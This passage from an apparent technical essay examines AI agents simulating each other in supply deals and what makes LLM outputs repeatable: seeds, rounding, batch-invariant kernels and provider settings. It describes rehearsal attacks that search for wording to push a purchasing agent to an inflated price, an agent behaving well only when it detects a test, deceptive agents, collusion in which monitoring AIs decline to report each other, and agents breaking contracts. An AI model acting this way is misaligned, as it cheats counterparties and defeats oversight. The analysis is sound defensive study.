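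The same draw costs the program something against a defector, because it sometimes cooperates without looking. Let the opponent cooperate with probability $p$. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$. In the table above, a player gains 3 when the other side cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating itself, so the opponent's average payoff is

$$3\left[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p\right] - p = 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)p$$

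As long as $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds, the opponent's expected payoff rises with its probability of cooperating, $p$, so it does best by always cooperating. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets 0.15, while one that always cooperates gets 2. Rewriting the opponent's code affects its expected payoff only if it changes $p$.

The calculation assumes that the opponent cooperates as often in the simulation as in the real game. That assumption holds for a program that receives only source code, because its input is the same both times. An AI agent may be able to tell a test from a real order, for example from the date or from a tool that returns made-up data, and could then behave well only in the test.

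The program needs a new random number at each level of simulation. If the programmer writes a fixed seed into it and every simulated copy restarts from that seed, each level draws the same first number. The program then either always stops and cooperates with everyone, including defectors, or always simulates, in which case two copies run each other forever.

The numbers can still be public, and it can help if they are. Programs have shared randomness when they read the same random numbers, for example from a published list. Tennenholtz's "folk theorem" says, roughly, that programs which read each other can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2025) extended simulation-based programs, which only run each other, to three or more players. They proved a similar theorem for these programs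 with shared randomness, and showed that without it the programs can't sustain every outcome Tennenholtz's theorem covers.

Shared random numbers can help a counterpart check whether an agent is following an agreed rule. Say two firms agree that an agent will honour 60% of its deals. If the counterpart simulates the agent with its own random numbers and sees a breach, it can't tell whether the agent is keeping to 60% or has slipped to 50%, so it would have to punish some honest agents or let some dishonest ones go. If both sides read the same number $U$ between 0 and 1, and the agreed rule is to honour whenever $U$ is below 0.6, then a breach in a single run at $U = 0.3$ proves that the agent has departed from the rule.

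The valve purchase doesn't need these techniques because only the supplier runs a simulation. The endless loop is a problem only if the manufacturer's agent also has a tool for running the supplier's agent and waits for its answer.

### When running the copy costs money, or does harm

Running a large model costs money, so the supplier has to decide whether a simulation is worth the price. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this kind of game in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), they found that costly simulation can bring about cooperation when distrust is the only barrier, but can also reduce welfare by making new threats possible.

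The trust game with a paid check is an example of the first kind, because the supplier wanted to deal and lacked only confidence in the agent.

A threat depends on the other side knowing about it, as Schelling's house buyer needed the seller to know about his bet. Suppose a manufacturer sets its agent to refuse every price above a certain figure. A supplier that hasn't run a copy of the agent may doubt the threat and quote its usual price, but one that has can see that the agent will certainly refuse, so it may lower its price. If the supplier also uses an agent, with a fixed minimum price above the manufacturer's maximum, the two lose a deal that both wanted.

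Simulation can also hurt both sides by revealing a useful secret. The two-crate inspection shows this with new, invented payoffs. An honest delivery gives each firm 2. If faulty valves get past the agent, the manufacturer loses 4 and the supplier gains 3. If the agent finds them, the manufacturer gets 0 and the supplier loses 3. When the agent picks a crate at random, cheating earns the supplier 0 on average, so the supplier delivers honestly and both firms get 2.

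If the supplier has a copy of the agent and its seed, it can run the inspection in advance and cheat on the crate that the agent won't inspect. Cheating now pays 3, so the manufacturer, foreseeing this, places no order and both firms end up with 0. The manufacturer would still order if a simulation cost the supplier more than the 1 it gains by cheating, or if the agent drew a fresh seed after delivery, because the copy would then show only that each crate is equally likely to be inspected.

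### Experiments with exposed code and written strategies

Four recent papers test versions of this setup with working programs or language models. None was designed to compare decoders, and they differ in what one side can see of the other.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents expose Python code. They first tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior by reading it, asking whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 88.0% right after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84.2% after they scrambled every name. Smaller models did much worse unless they reasoned step by step. Telling Mistral Small to do so raised its accuracy from 40.2% to 79.7%.

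The models were significantly less accurate on programs that used random numbers than on deterministic ones. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers found the right answers by running the programs, and one run of a random program shows only one possible outcome. Running a deterministic program for ten rounds gives the right answer, whereas even the best model was wrong about one program in eight when it read the code, so a counterpart that can run the code has little reason to rely on reading it.

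In a second experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each match had ten stages and was run ten times independently. Before every stage after the first, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and then write a new one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score substantially more than their opponents.

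In this set-up, the decoder matters only while the language model is writing the program. After that, the choices are made by an ordinary program, which is random only if its code uses random numbers. The manufacturer could likewise have its language model write a short rule, such as "accept if the invoice matches the quoted price and the order is under $50,000", and submit that in place of the agent. The supplier could run the rule on a laptop without the model, the seed or the provider's hardware. However, the rule would have to cover every case in advance, and firms use language models partly because the models can handle letters that nobody anticipated.

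Lin and colleagues also had agents exchange code. They point out that a language model can read a program, whereas one neural network can't make use of another's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers with no readable structure. In their method, o4-mini reads the other agent's program, writes one in response, and revises it after seeing test results and scores. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome. In a harder game, where two agents had to meet on a grid to collect food, the average score was unstable and fell in the later stages.

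We can learn little about distrust from these results, because the players had no reason to deceive each other. Lin and colleagues justify the open exchange of code partly for that reason. They name the model used in the experiments but give no sampling settings. They may have been unable to set any, since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o4-mini, generally don't accept them. As in the previous paper, the finished programs chose the actions.

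In Glass's game, each player writes a short document in plain English, rather than code, saying how they would divide a sum of money. The decision may depend on the other player's document. One player acts as "dictator" and either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and applies the dictator's to decide which. Each of nine documents, together about 500 words long, was paired with every document, including itself, in both roles. "Mirror", which shares if and only if the other document would share with it, scored highest with 59.1 points. A document that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4.

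When two Mirrors meet, the loop from the simulation programs appears again. Each shares only if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the text. The language model gives an answer instead of running forever, and it chose sharing on the grounds that reciprocal strategies are cooperative in nature. Glass argues that whoever wrote such a document would probably want this, but accepts that logic alone doesn't settle it. The outcome therefore depends on both the documents and the model that reads them.

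To see how much the results depended on the model, he repeated all 81 decisions with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as the original in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the differences were in borderline cases, such as whether a document counts as helping exploiters. In eight of Fable's rounds, a safety filter blocked the harmless text and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

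Two firms that wanted to deal on this basis would have to agree on a judge model and also on its decoding settings, since sampling could change the verdict on a borderline case from one run to the next. Glass's protocol gives the models and the prompt but no temperature or seed, and agreement between different models doesn't show how often one model would repeat its own verdict.

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when each side has only partial information about the other's identity. They used eight fixed programs, including DupocBot, rather than language models, so there was no decoder to set. Each program received a list of opponents it might be facing, with a probability for each. They varied how much the list revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for the opponent's exact identity. They also varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how likely it had to be that the opponent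 was one a program would cooperate with before the program cooperated.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. In one series, with the required probability at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed. In the simulations, programs with higher payoffs became more common, and every population ended up at the cooperative equilibrium. With the required probability at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, and with it at 1, transparency had to be complete.

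The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The researchers also consider cooperation dangerous in some settings. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation means neither reports, and letting the systems inspect each other could make such collusion easier.

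The same paper proves that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, then observing each other adds nothing, and the stable outcomes with fixed programs are those of the original game. A supplier that can test the agent but not see inside it can face this problem. If it tries the agent on a hundred sample orders, it learns how the agent replies to those hundred, but the manufacturer could have the agent reply differently to any other order. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees the same reply to the same input. The supplier needs to run the agent on the real order, or on test orders that the agent can't distinguish from real ones.

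### Private rehearsal

A supplier with a copy of the manufacturer's agent can predict the reply to its message, and it can also test other messages. It can write a hundred openings, run each one in private, and send the one that gets the best reply. The manufacturer sees only that message, which appears ordinary.

Suppose 1% of the supplier's possible openings lead an agent that uses greedy decoding to accept a price above the quoted one. A supplier that tries openings at random needs 100 attempts on average to find one that works, with a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and 95% within 300. At a made-up cost of 5 cents a run, 300 attempts cost $15, while an extra 2% on a $50,000 order is worth $1,000. The successful opening is then certain to work on the real agent, and on every later order where the rest of the context is the same.

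A sampled agent that concedes 1% of the time whatever the opening would be much harder to exploit than the greedy agent, even though both would concede 1% of the time on average to randomly chosen openings. Rehearsal raises the supplier's success rate against the greedy agent from 1% to 100%, but leaves it at 1% against the sampled one. Real sampled agents presumably fall between these two, with some openings working better than others, and the supplier would have to run each opening many times to find out which.

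Greedy decoding also magnifies small effects. If an opening raises the probability of a concession from 0.49 to 0.51 in a choice between two tokens, a sampled agent concedes only slightly more often, but a greedy agent switches from always refusing to always conceding. The supplier only has to find wording that raises the probability above 0.5. Sampling gives little protection against an opening that raises it to 0.95.

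A published seed does not protect an agent from a counterpart that can rehearse the deal. The problem is worse if the sampler computes each seed from the preceding words, because even a rewording that keeps the meaning then produces a new draw. If the agent accepts an inflated price 5% of the time, a supplier could test about 20 wordings of the same offer and send one that the agent accepts, without having to persuade it.

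Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment offers some indirect evidence on how much an opponent gains from seeing inside an agent. Their deceptive agents gained little even though they could read the other side's code. But the agents they played against wrote a new program at every stage and could respond to what had been done to them, so a weakness might not last. A purchasing agent with fixed weights and instructions and a greedy decoder would keep the same weakness until somebody noticed it.

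The manufacturer has several ways to reduce the damage. It can rehearse against its own agent first and correct the instructions. It can put the most important limits outside the model, for instance in payment software that rejects any invoice above the quoted price, so that no wording can bypass them. It can also let the supplier query the agent on a server that counts the runs, instead of handing over a copy.

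Another arrangement would let the supplier predict the reply without letting it test unlimited versions of its message. The supplier first seals its message with a published fingerprint, as the manufacturer could seal a seed. The manufacturer then lets it run the agent once, on that message. If the supplier likes the reply, it buys the steel and sends the message, and the manufacturer checks the message against the fingerprint. To try different wording, the supplier has to seal a new message, so the manufacturer can count its attempts and refuse to go on.

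## Does the same setting produce the same output twice?

A rehearsal helps the supplier only if the real agent later gives the same reply as the copy. In theory it should, because the same weights, context, decoder and seed produce the same output. In practice, people who send the same prompt twice at temperature zero often get two different texts, even when they run the model on their own machines. Rounding errors cause most of these differences. Engineers can remove many of the differences, but the fixes slow the model down, and only whoever controls the servers can apply them.

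### Rounding and the order of addition

To compute a logit, a graphics processor (GPU) adds up thousands of small products. It rounds its running totals, and the rounding depends on the order in which it adds the products. Many servers use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078.

Yuan and colleagues use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show that a rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

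A difference like this can change the purchasing agent's choice. Suppose the hardware keeps three significant digits and "counter" has a logit of 10.1. The logit for "accept" is the sum of a large part, 10.0, and four small parts of 0.04 each. Its true value is 10.16, so greedy decoding should pick "accept". If the hardware adds the small parts first, it gets 0.16, then 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2, and the agent accepts. If it starts with the large part, every addition gives 10.04, which it rounds back to 10.0. The logit for "accept" is then lower than the logit for "counter", so the agent makes a counter-offer.

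### Why a busy server adds in a different order

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that outputs don't vary because a GPU's parallel cores may finish in an unpredictable order, as programmers often assume. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. Some GPU operations do depend on which core finishes first, but a language model normally uses none of them when it generates text.

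The order changes because a server processes requests from many users in a batch, which makes better use of the GPU. The routine that performs each operation on the GPU, called a kernel, adapts to the size of the batch. With a large batch, it can give every core complete sums to work out. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a long sum among several cores and add their partial totals. Each method gives the same answer every time, but the two can round differently.

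The agent's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. What those people write makes no difference to the arithmetic. The earlier formula for the output needs another input:

$$\text{output} = F(\text{weights}, \text{context}, \text{decoder}, \text{seed}, \text{order of arithmetic})$$

The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but customers can't see the other requests in their batch. Thinking Machines Lab notes that other kinds of processor have the same problem.

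### How one token changes the rest of the text

To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one different token can change everything after it.

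If each token has a small chance $p$ of flipping, and flips are independent, the chance of at least one flip in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

which grows quickly with the length of the text:

| Chance of a flip per token | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |

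Flips are less evenly spread in practice than in the formula. A rate of one flip per 390 tokens would leave about 7.8% of 1,000-token texts unchanged, which matches the share of the most common Feynman answer. But at that rate, about 230 of the 1,000 answers should have diverged within the first 102 tokens, and none did. Flips happen where two tokens are almost equally likely to be chosen, so the risk depends on how many of these near ties a text contains.

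In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again with the server batching requests, and compared 512 tokens of each answer. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. After the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

Two tokens can be in a near tie even when their probabilities differ by several percentage points. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, both were at about 46.6%, with "have" just ahead. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of about 0.125 between the logits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have closed the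 gap of almost six percentage points.

### What this means for a one-word reply

The purchasing agent in the running example has logits of 2.0 for "accept" and 1.5 for "counter". Rounding errors are very unlikely to close that 0.5 gap, so if the agent decodes greedily and answers in one word, its reply is repeatable even on a server that produces a different long essay every time.

A fixed seed gives less protection than greedy decoding. Gumbel-max sampling adds noise to each logit before comparing them, and the noise can create a near tie where the logits alone have none. If rounding lowers the logit for "accept" by 0.01, the probability of "accept" falls by about a quarter of a percentage point, so about one seed in 400 gives a different reply. Greedy decoding would be unaffected. Yuan and colleagues also mention that a different order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers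 itself.

The agent's reply is also harder to repeat if the agent reasons before it answers. A one-word reply might follow 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a flip in any of them changes the context for the reply. Most such changes may be harmless, like the one between "Queens" and "New York City", which were both correct, but these experiments didn't measure how often a flip changes a decision. The supplier could test this by running its copy many times with different batch sizes. If a hundred such runs all end in "accept", the chance of a different reply is probably below 3%, provided the batches resemble those on the real server.

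Rounding also makes cheating harder to prove. If the agent's text differs from the rehearsal, the manufacturer may have changed the instructions, or a busier server may have changed the rounding. Suppose the manufacturer forfeited a deposit of 1.5 whenever the texts differed, and they differed in 9.5% of honest runs. An honest manufacturer would then lose an average of 0.14 per deal because of rounding.

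### Changing the hardware

The supplier's copy will probably run on different machines from the real agent. To test how much the hardware matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (Nvidia's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models, both distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, reason at length before they answer and could write up to 32,768 tokens. The other two had a limit of 2,048.

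The table gives results for one model of each kind on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The figures are standard deviations across the 12 set-ups, so zero means all 12 gave the same result.

| Model and number format | Spread in accuracy (percentage points) | Spread in answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B), BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| The same, FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
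| The same, FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-reasoning model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), BF16 | 1.71 | 211 |
| The same, FP32 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy figures can understate how much the text varies, because two different texts can reach the same answer. The nine-point spread means that changes in hardware and batch size altered some final answers as well as the wording. A supplier that rehearsed with a copy of a reasoning agent on different hardware might see the copy accept an order that the real agent would refuse.

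The number format had a large effect. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for a number's digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors are much smaller and rarely change which token ranks first. Some errors remain, and on another set of mathematics problems the reasoning model's answers still varied in length by 139 tokens with FP32, compared with 2,774 with BF16.

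FP32 also needs twice the memory of a 16-bit format. The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes in 16 bits and 28 in FP32. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues wrote LayerCast, an add-on for vLLM that stores the weights in 16 bits and does all the calculations in FP32.

### Making the batch size irrelevant

Thinking Machines Lab took another approach, which keeps the rounding errors but makes them the same every time. It rewrote the kernels to be batch-invariant, meaning that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The company had to change matrix multiplication, normalization (which rescales numbers within the network), and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens).

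Attention was the hardest part because the sums get longer as the text grows. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 numbers into four groups of 250 to use four cores, then use a different number of groups when the server is busier. The new kernel fixes the group size instead. It always splits 1,000 numbers into three groups of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition stays the same.

With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

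The deterministic kernels were also slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, vLLM produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with its usual kernels. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut that to 42, still 62% longer than normal. The company had made little effort to optimise the kernels and called the slowdown "not disastrous".

Thinking Machines Lab had estimated that its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, but Gond and colleagues measured a gap of 63% when they tested one layer from Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested SGLang, a competitor to vLLM for running models. With ten requests at once, it generated 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. If the eleventh request needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the speed fell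 to about 415 tokens per second, less than half the speed without that request.

LLM-42 is a modified version of SGLang that generates text with the normal fast kernels and then checks it. After a few dozen tokens, it runs the model over them again in a batch of fixed size, so the kernels always add numbers in the same order. This check is fast because the model can process existing tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time. If the tokens all match, the server releases them to the user; otherwise, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

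LLM-42 slows the server only in proportion to the share of requests that need determinism, so the slowdown is small when few do. This would suit the manufacturer, whose agent may exchange many messages with the supplier but has only one reply that must be repeatable. To reproduce that reply exactly, the supplier would presumably also have to run LLM-42, with the same batch size for the checks.

A simpler option is to process the decisive request in a batch of one. Gond and colleagues reject this for ordinary servers because it wastes most of the GPU's capacity. For a few large orders a day, the wasted capacity might cost less than installing special kernels.

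### What an operator still has to hold fixed

vLLM and SGLang have adopted batch-invariant kernels, according to Gond and colleagues. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built their deterministic mode on Thinking Machines Lab's work. An operator with an open-weight model can therefore get repeatable output without writing any kernels.

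These kernels deal only with batch size. Thinking Machines Lab warns that results may still differ between GPU types or software versions, even if each gives the same result every time. Running a model on several GPUs can also introduce variation, because the GPUs have to add their partial results together. Gond and colleagues report that batch size can affect the outcome when GPUs pass these results around a ring, which is a common method, but not when they combine them in a tree and the operator chooses the right settings.

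If the manufacturer wants the supplier's copy to match its agent, it has to specify the GPU type, the number of GPUs, the number format and the exact software versions, along with the weights, context, decoder and seed. The supplier then has to buy or rent matching hardware. The supplier could use FP32 to tolerate some differences between machines, but only if the manufacturer's agent uses FP32 too.

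The specification also has to last as long as the promise. If the manufacturer installs a software update between the rehearsal and the order, the reply could change even if nobody changes the agent's instructions. An operator can keep an old version running for one important deal, but promising never to update its servers would be risky, since updates also fix security flaws.

### What the commercial providers allow

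An operator that rents its model can't apply these fixes, because the provider chooses the kernels, the hardware and the batches. By late 2026, providers' APIs also offered fewer sampling settings than before.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists the seed setting as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI discourages its use and may remove it. The setting never guaranteed repeatable output. The page also lists as deprecated the system fingerprint, a code that comes with each response and identifies the configuration behind it. The fingerprint helps an operator notice that OpenAI has altered its servers between two runs, so without it the operator has less evidence about why a reply has changed.

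The page still lists temperature, from 0 to 2, with a warning that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. For models that support it, OpenAI can also return the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. An operator could use these to check whether "accept" was much more likely than the alternatives or nearly tied with one, which may be a better guide to repeatability than the temperature setting.

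Anthropic already rejects non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k on its newer models. It has gone further by removing these settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, where any request that includes them fails, according to *Model deprecations*. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* and *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, which cover Anthropic's newest models, all tell developers to leave the three settings out. For Haiku 5.5, the company advises developers to guide the model through its instructions instead.

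Some older models still seem to accept a non-default temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 mention such requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, presumably made through an earlier version of the API. But Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice or more before it retires a public model, and on 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later. Once a model is retired, customers can no longer rerun its old exchanges through Anthropic's own API, whatever settings they recorded.

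An operator can also believe it has fixed the decoder when it hasn't. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, warns that it ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. A manufacturer that requests temperature zero there gets a normal reply and no error message, so it could tell the supplier in good faith, but wrongly, that its agent decodes greedily.

Hidden reasoning causes another difficulty with Anthropic's recent models. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning mode is always on, so even a one-word reply may depend on many tokens that the supplier never sees. That reasoning can be reused only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If the supplier uses its own account to rerun a conversation recorded in an unlinked one, Anthropic removes the earlier reasoning before the model reads it, and the request still succeeds. The supplier would then be testing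 the agent on a different context, which it could discover by turning on an optional report of what was removed.

Google Cloud promises only a best effort for its seed setting. None of these three providers therefore gives an operator a fixed decoder that a supplier could count on. The manufacturer can offer one if it runs an open-weight model on machines it controls, or if it hires a company that guarantees the kernels, hardware and software versions by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic could sell such a service too, since they control everything it requires, but both have been withdrawing the settings it would use.

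## With the decoder fixed, what can still change the agent's choice?

If the manufacturer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, decodes greedily and has removed the rounding differences between runs, its agent always makes the same choice given the same context. But the supplier wrote only a small part of that context and usually can't see the rest. The model may also change.

| Part of the input | Who can change it | How the real order could differ from the supplier's test |
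|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The manufacturer | A manager has added "keep costs down this quarter" |
| Memory | The manufacturer or the agent | The agent has saved a note about a late delivery |
| Tool results | Whoever runs the tool | The stock database shows 400 valves instead of 40 |
| Date and time | Nobody | The test ran on Monday and the order arrives on Friday |
| Earlier messages | Both sides | The supplier opened with a different price |
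| Weights | Whoever runs the model | A new version has replaced the old one |
| Wording of the final request | The manufacturer | "Confirm the order" has become "Decide whether to confirm the order" |

Some of these changes give the agent a good reason to reply differently. For example, a buyer with 400 valves in stock may not need more. Others, like a new date, should make no difference but still alter the logits.

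Experiments with negotiating agents suggest that a few hidden words in a prompt can determine whether a deal happens. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) prompted a buyer agent and a seller agent with an emotion each and had them bargain over consumer products. Angry buyers got large concessions but almost never closed a deal, while happy buyers got smaller concessions and closed more deals.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents told only to maximise their own utility did not reliably keep their contracts. They broke far fewer when the prompt included an instruction not to defect unilaterally, or a statement that the two sides would deal again. Much of the agents' advantage in utility had come from defecting, so a manufacturer may be tempted to leave out such a line, and the supplier wouldn't know.

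The earlier conversation can also change the agent's choice. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on what each side valued. Tool results can vary in form as well as content. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on twelve measures, one of which covers harmless changes such as a different date format or a new order of fields in a database reply. Overall reliability had improved only slightly as the models became more capable.

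### Forking tokens

A small change in the context may alter only a few of the tokens that a greedy agent picks, but even one altered token can change its choice. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that some positions in a text are "forking tokens", where a different but plausible token leads to a very different outcome.

To find forking tokens, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write an answer. At each position, they swapped in the other tokens with a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the text 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers. At a forking token, the mix of final answers changes abruptly.

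In one physics question, the model's equation correctly gave 8.9 m/s², but when the model wrote the result, the first digit had a 54% probability of being 9 and a 29% probability of being 8. Greedy decoding chose 9 and continued to 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth, which was wrong. In a mathematics problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

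The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% in a simple coin-flip puzzle to 63% in a letter-joining puzzle. It was between 27% and 43% in the mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, with about 30 questions per task.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found forks in two open-weight models newer than GPT-3.5, each with eight billion parameters. When they sampled hundreds of continuations from each position, the mix of final answers changed smoothly except at a few forking points. Much of the volatility seen in smaller samples was sampling noise. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so forks may be more or less common in negotiations.

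Forks don't always occur where the model is uncertain. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that two tokens may be nearly tied because they mean the same thing, like "company" and "company's", and that the only way to find out is to continue the text from each. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used a model's confidence to choose where to branch, and 83% of the branches on a set of competition problems came during or right after a key reasoning step.

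Even with greedy decoding, a small change to the model can change which word it picks, and the rest of the answer can change as a result. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) slightly weakened a small Llama model's built-in preference for common words and compared its greedy answers before and after. In one problem, both answers began "There are 4 friends". The original model then wrote a comma and left the birthday host out of its count, while the altered model wrote "invited" and got the right answer.

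A supplier with almost the right context can therefore predict nearly every token and still be wrong about whether the agent will accept its offer. Suppose the supplier's copy of the agent lacks one line of memory, and the real agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning before it replies. The supplier later gets the full text and checks which token its copy would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. The copy's choice matches the real agent's at 499 positions. At the other, the copy assigns 51% to "So" and 49% to "However", and the real agent assigns the reverse. The missing line had to shift the gap between the two logits by only 0.08. The real agent then makes a counter-offer, whereas the copy, writing its own text, would have accepted.

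The copy matched 99.8% of the tokens but differed on "However". The supplier would have been better off with a copy that matched that word, even if it differed on 50 synonyms elsewhere.

### The same seed under a changed prompt

If the agent samples with a fixed seed, its choice at a fork depends on the noise as well as the logits. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) studies what a model would have written if one word had been different but the noise had stayed the same. The method saves the random-number generator's state at every token, then uses it to recreate the same noise for the changed text.

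With Gumbel-max sampling and the same noise, the chosen token stays the same unless another token's probability rises relative to its own. If the model picks A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, it will pick A again when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A already had the highest sum of logit and noise, and the change increased its lead.

Suppose an extra line in the purchasing agent's context lowers the logit for "accept" and leaves "counter" at 1.5 and "refuse" at 0.5. Seeds A and B add the same noise as in the first section, and the temperature is 1.

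| Logit for accept | Greedy reply | Reply with seed A | Reply with seed B | Chance of accept over all seeds | Share of seeds whose reply has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (original) | accept | counter | accept | 0.55 | – |
| 1.9 | accept | counter | accept | 0.52 | 2.5% |
| 1.6 | accept | counter | accept | 0.45 | 10% |
| 1.4 | counter | counter | accept | 0.40 | 15% |

The last column equals the fall in the probability of "accept". A seed that gave "counter" or "refuse" before still gives the same answer, because both have gained on "accept" and the gap between them hasn't changed. The choice changes only for some of the seeds that gave "accept".

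Greedy decoding keeps giving "accept" until the logit for "accept" falls below 1.5. With a fixed seed, the risk of a different reply grows gradually as the logit falls, and a particular seed may be safer than greedy decoding. Seed B puts "accept" ahead by 1.3, so it still gives "accept" in the last row, where greedy decoding gives "counter". If the logit falls to 1.9, the old and new replies match 97.5% of the time with the same seed, compared with only about 42% when each run uses a fresh seed.

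These figures assume that the decision gets the same noise both times. The generator supplies new noise for each token the agent writes, so if the changed context makes the agent's reasoning one token longer, the decisive word moves to the next position and gets that position's noise. If that noise happened to be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the numbers from seed B, an agent running on seed A would switch from "counter" to "accept" even if its logits hadn't changed. Chatzi and colleagues also warn that reusing a seed isn't enough when the inputs differ in length.

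Once one token differs, the rest of the text can diverge even when the noise is correctly aligned. The researchers had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The next sentence was identical, but then the stories diverged. Lyra lost everyone she loved, while Maeve was reunited with her lost love.

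They also tested the method on 2,000 chat prompts with two models, replacing one token in each answer and regenerating the text after it. The new text was closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they drew fresh noise. The same held with top-p filtering, although filtering removes the guarantee that a chosen token stays chosen when its odds improve.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gave different models the same noise and needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare them on standard benchmarks. After a model update, a manufacturer could use this technique to compare the old and new versions of its agent before telling the supplier that nothing important had changed.

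### How far wording moves decisions

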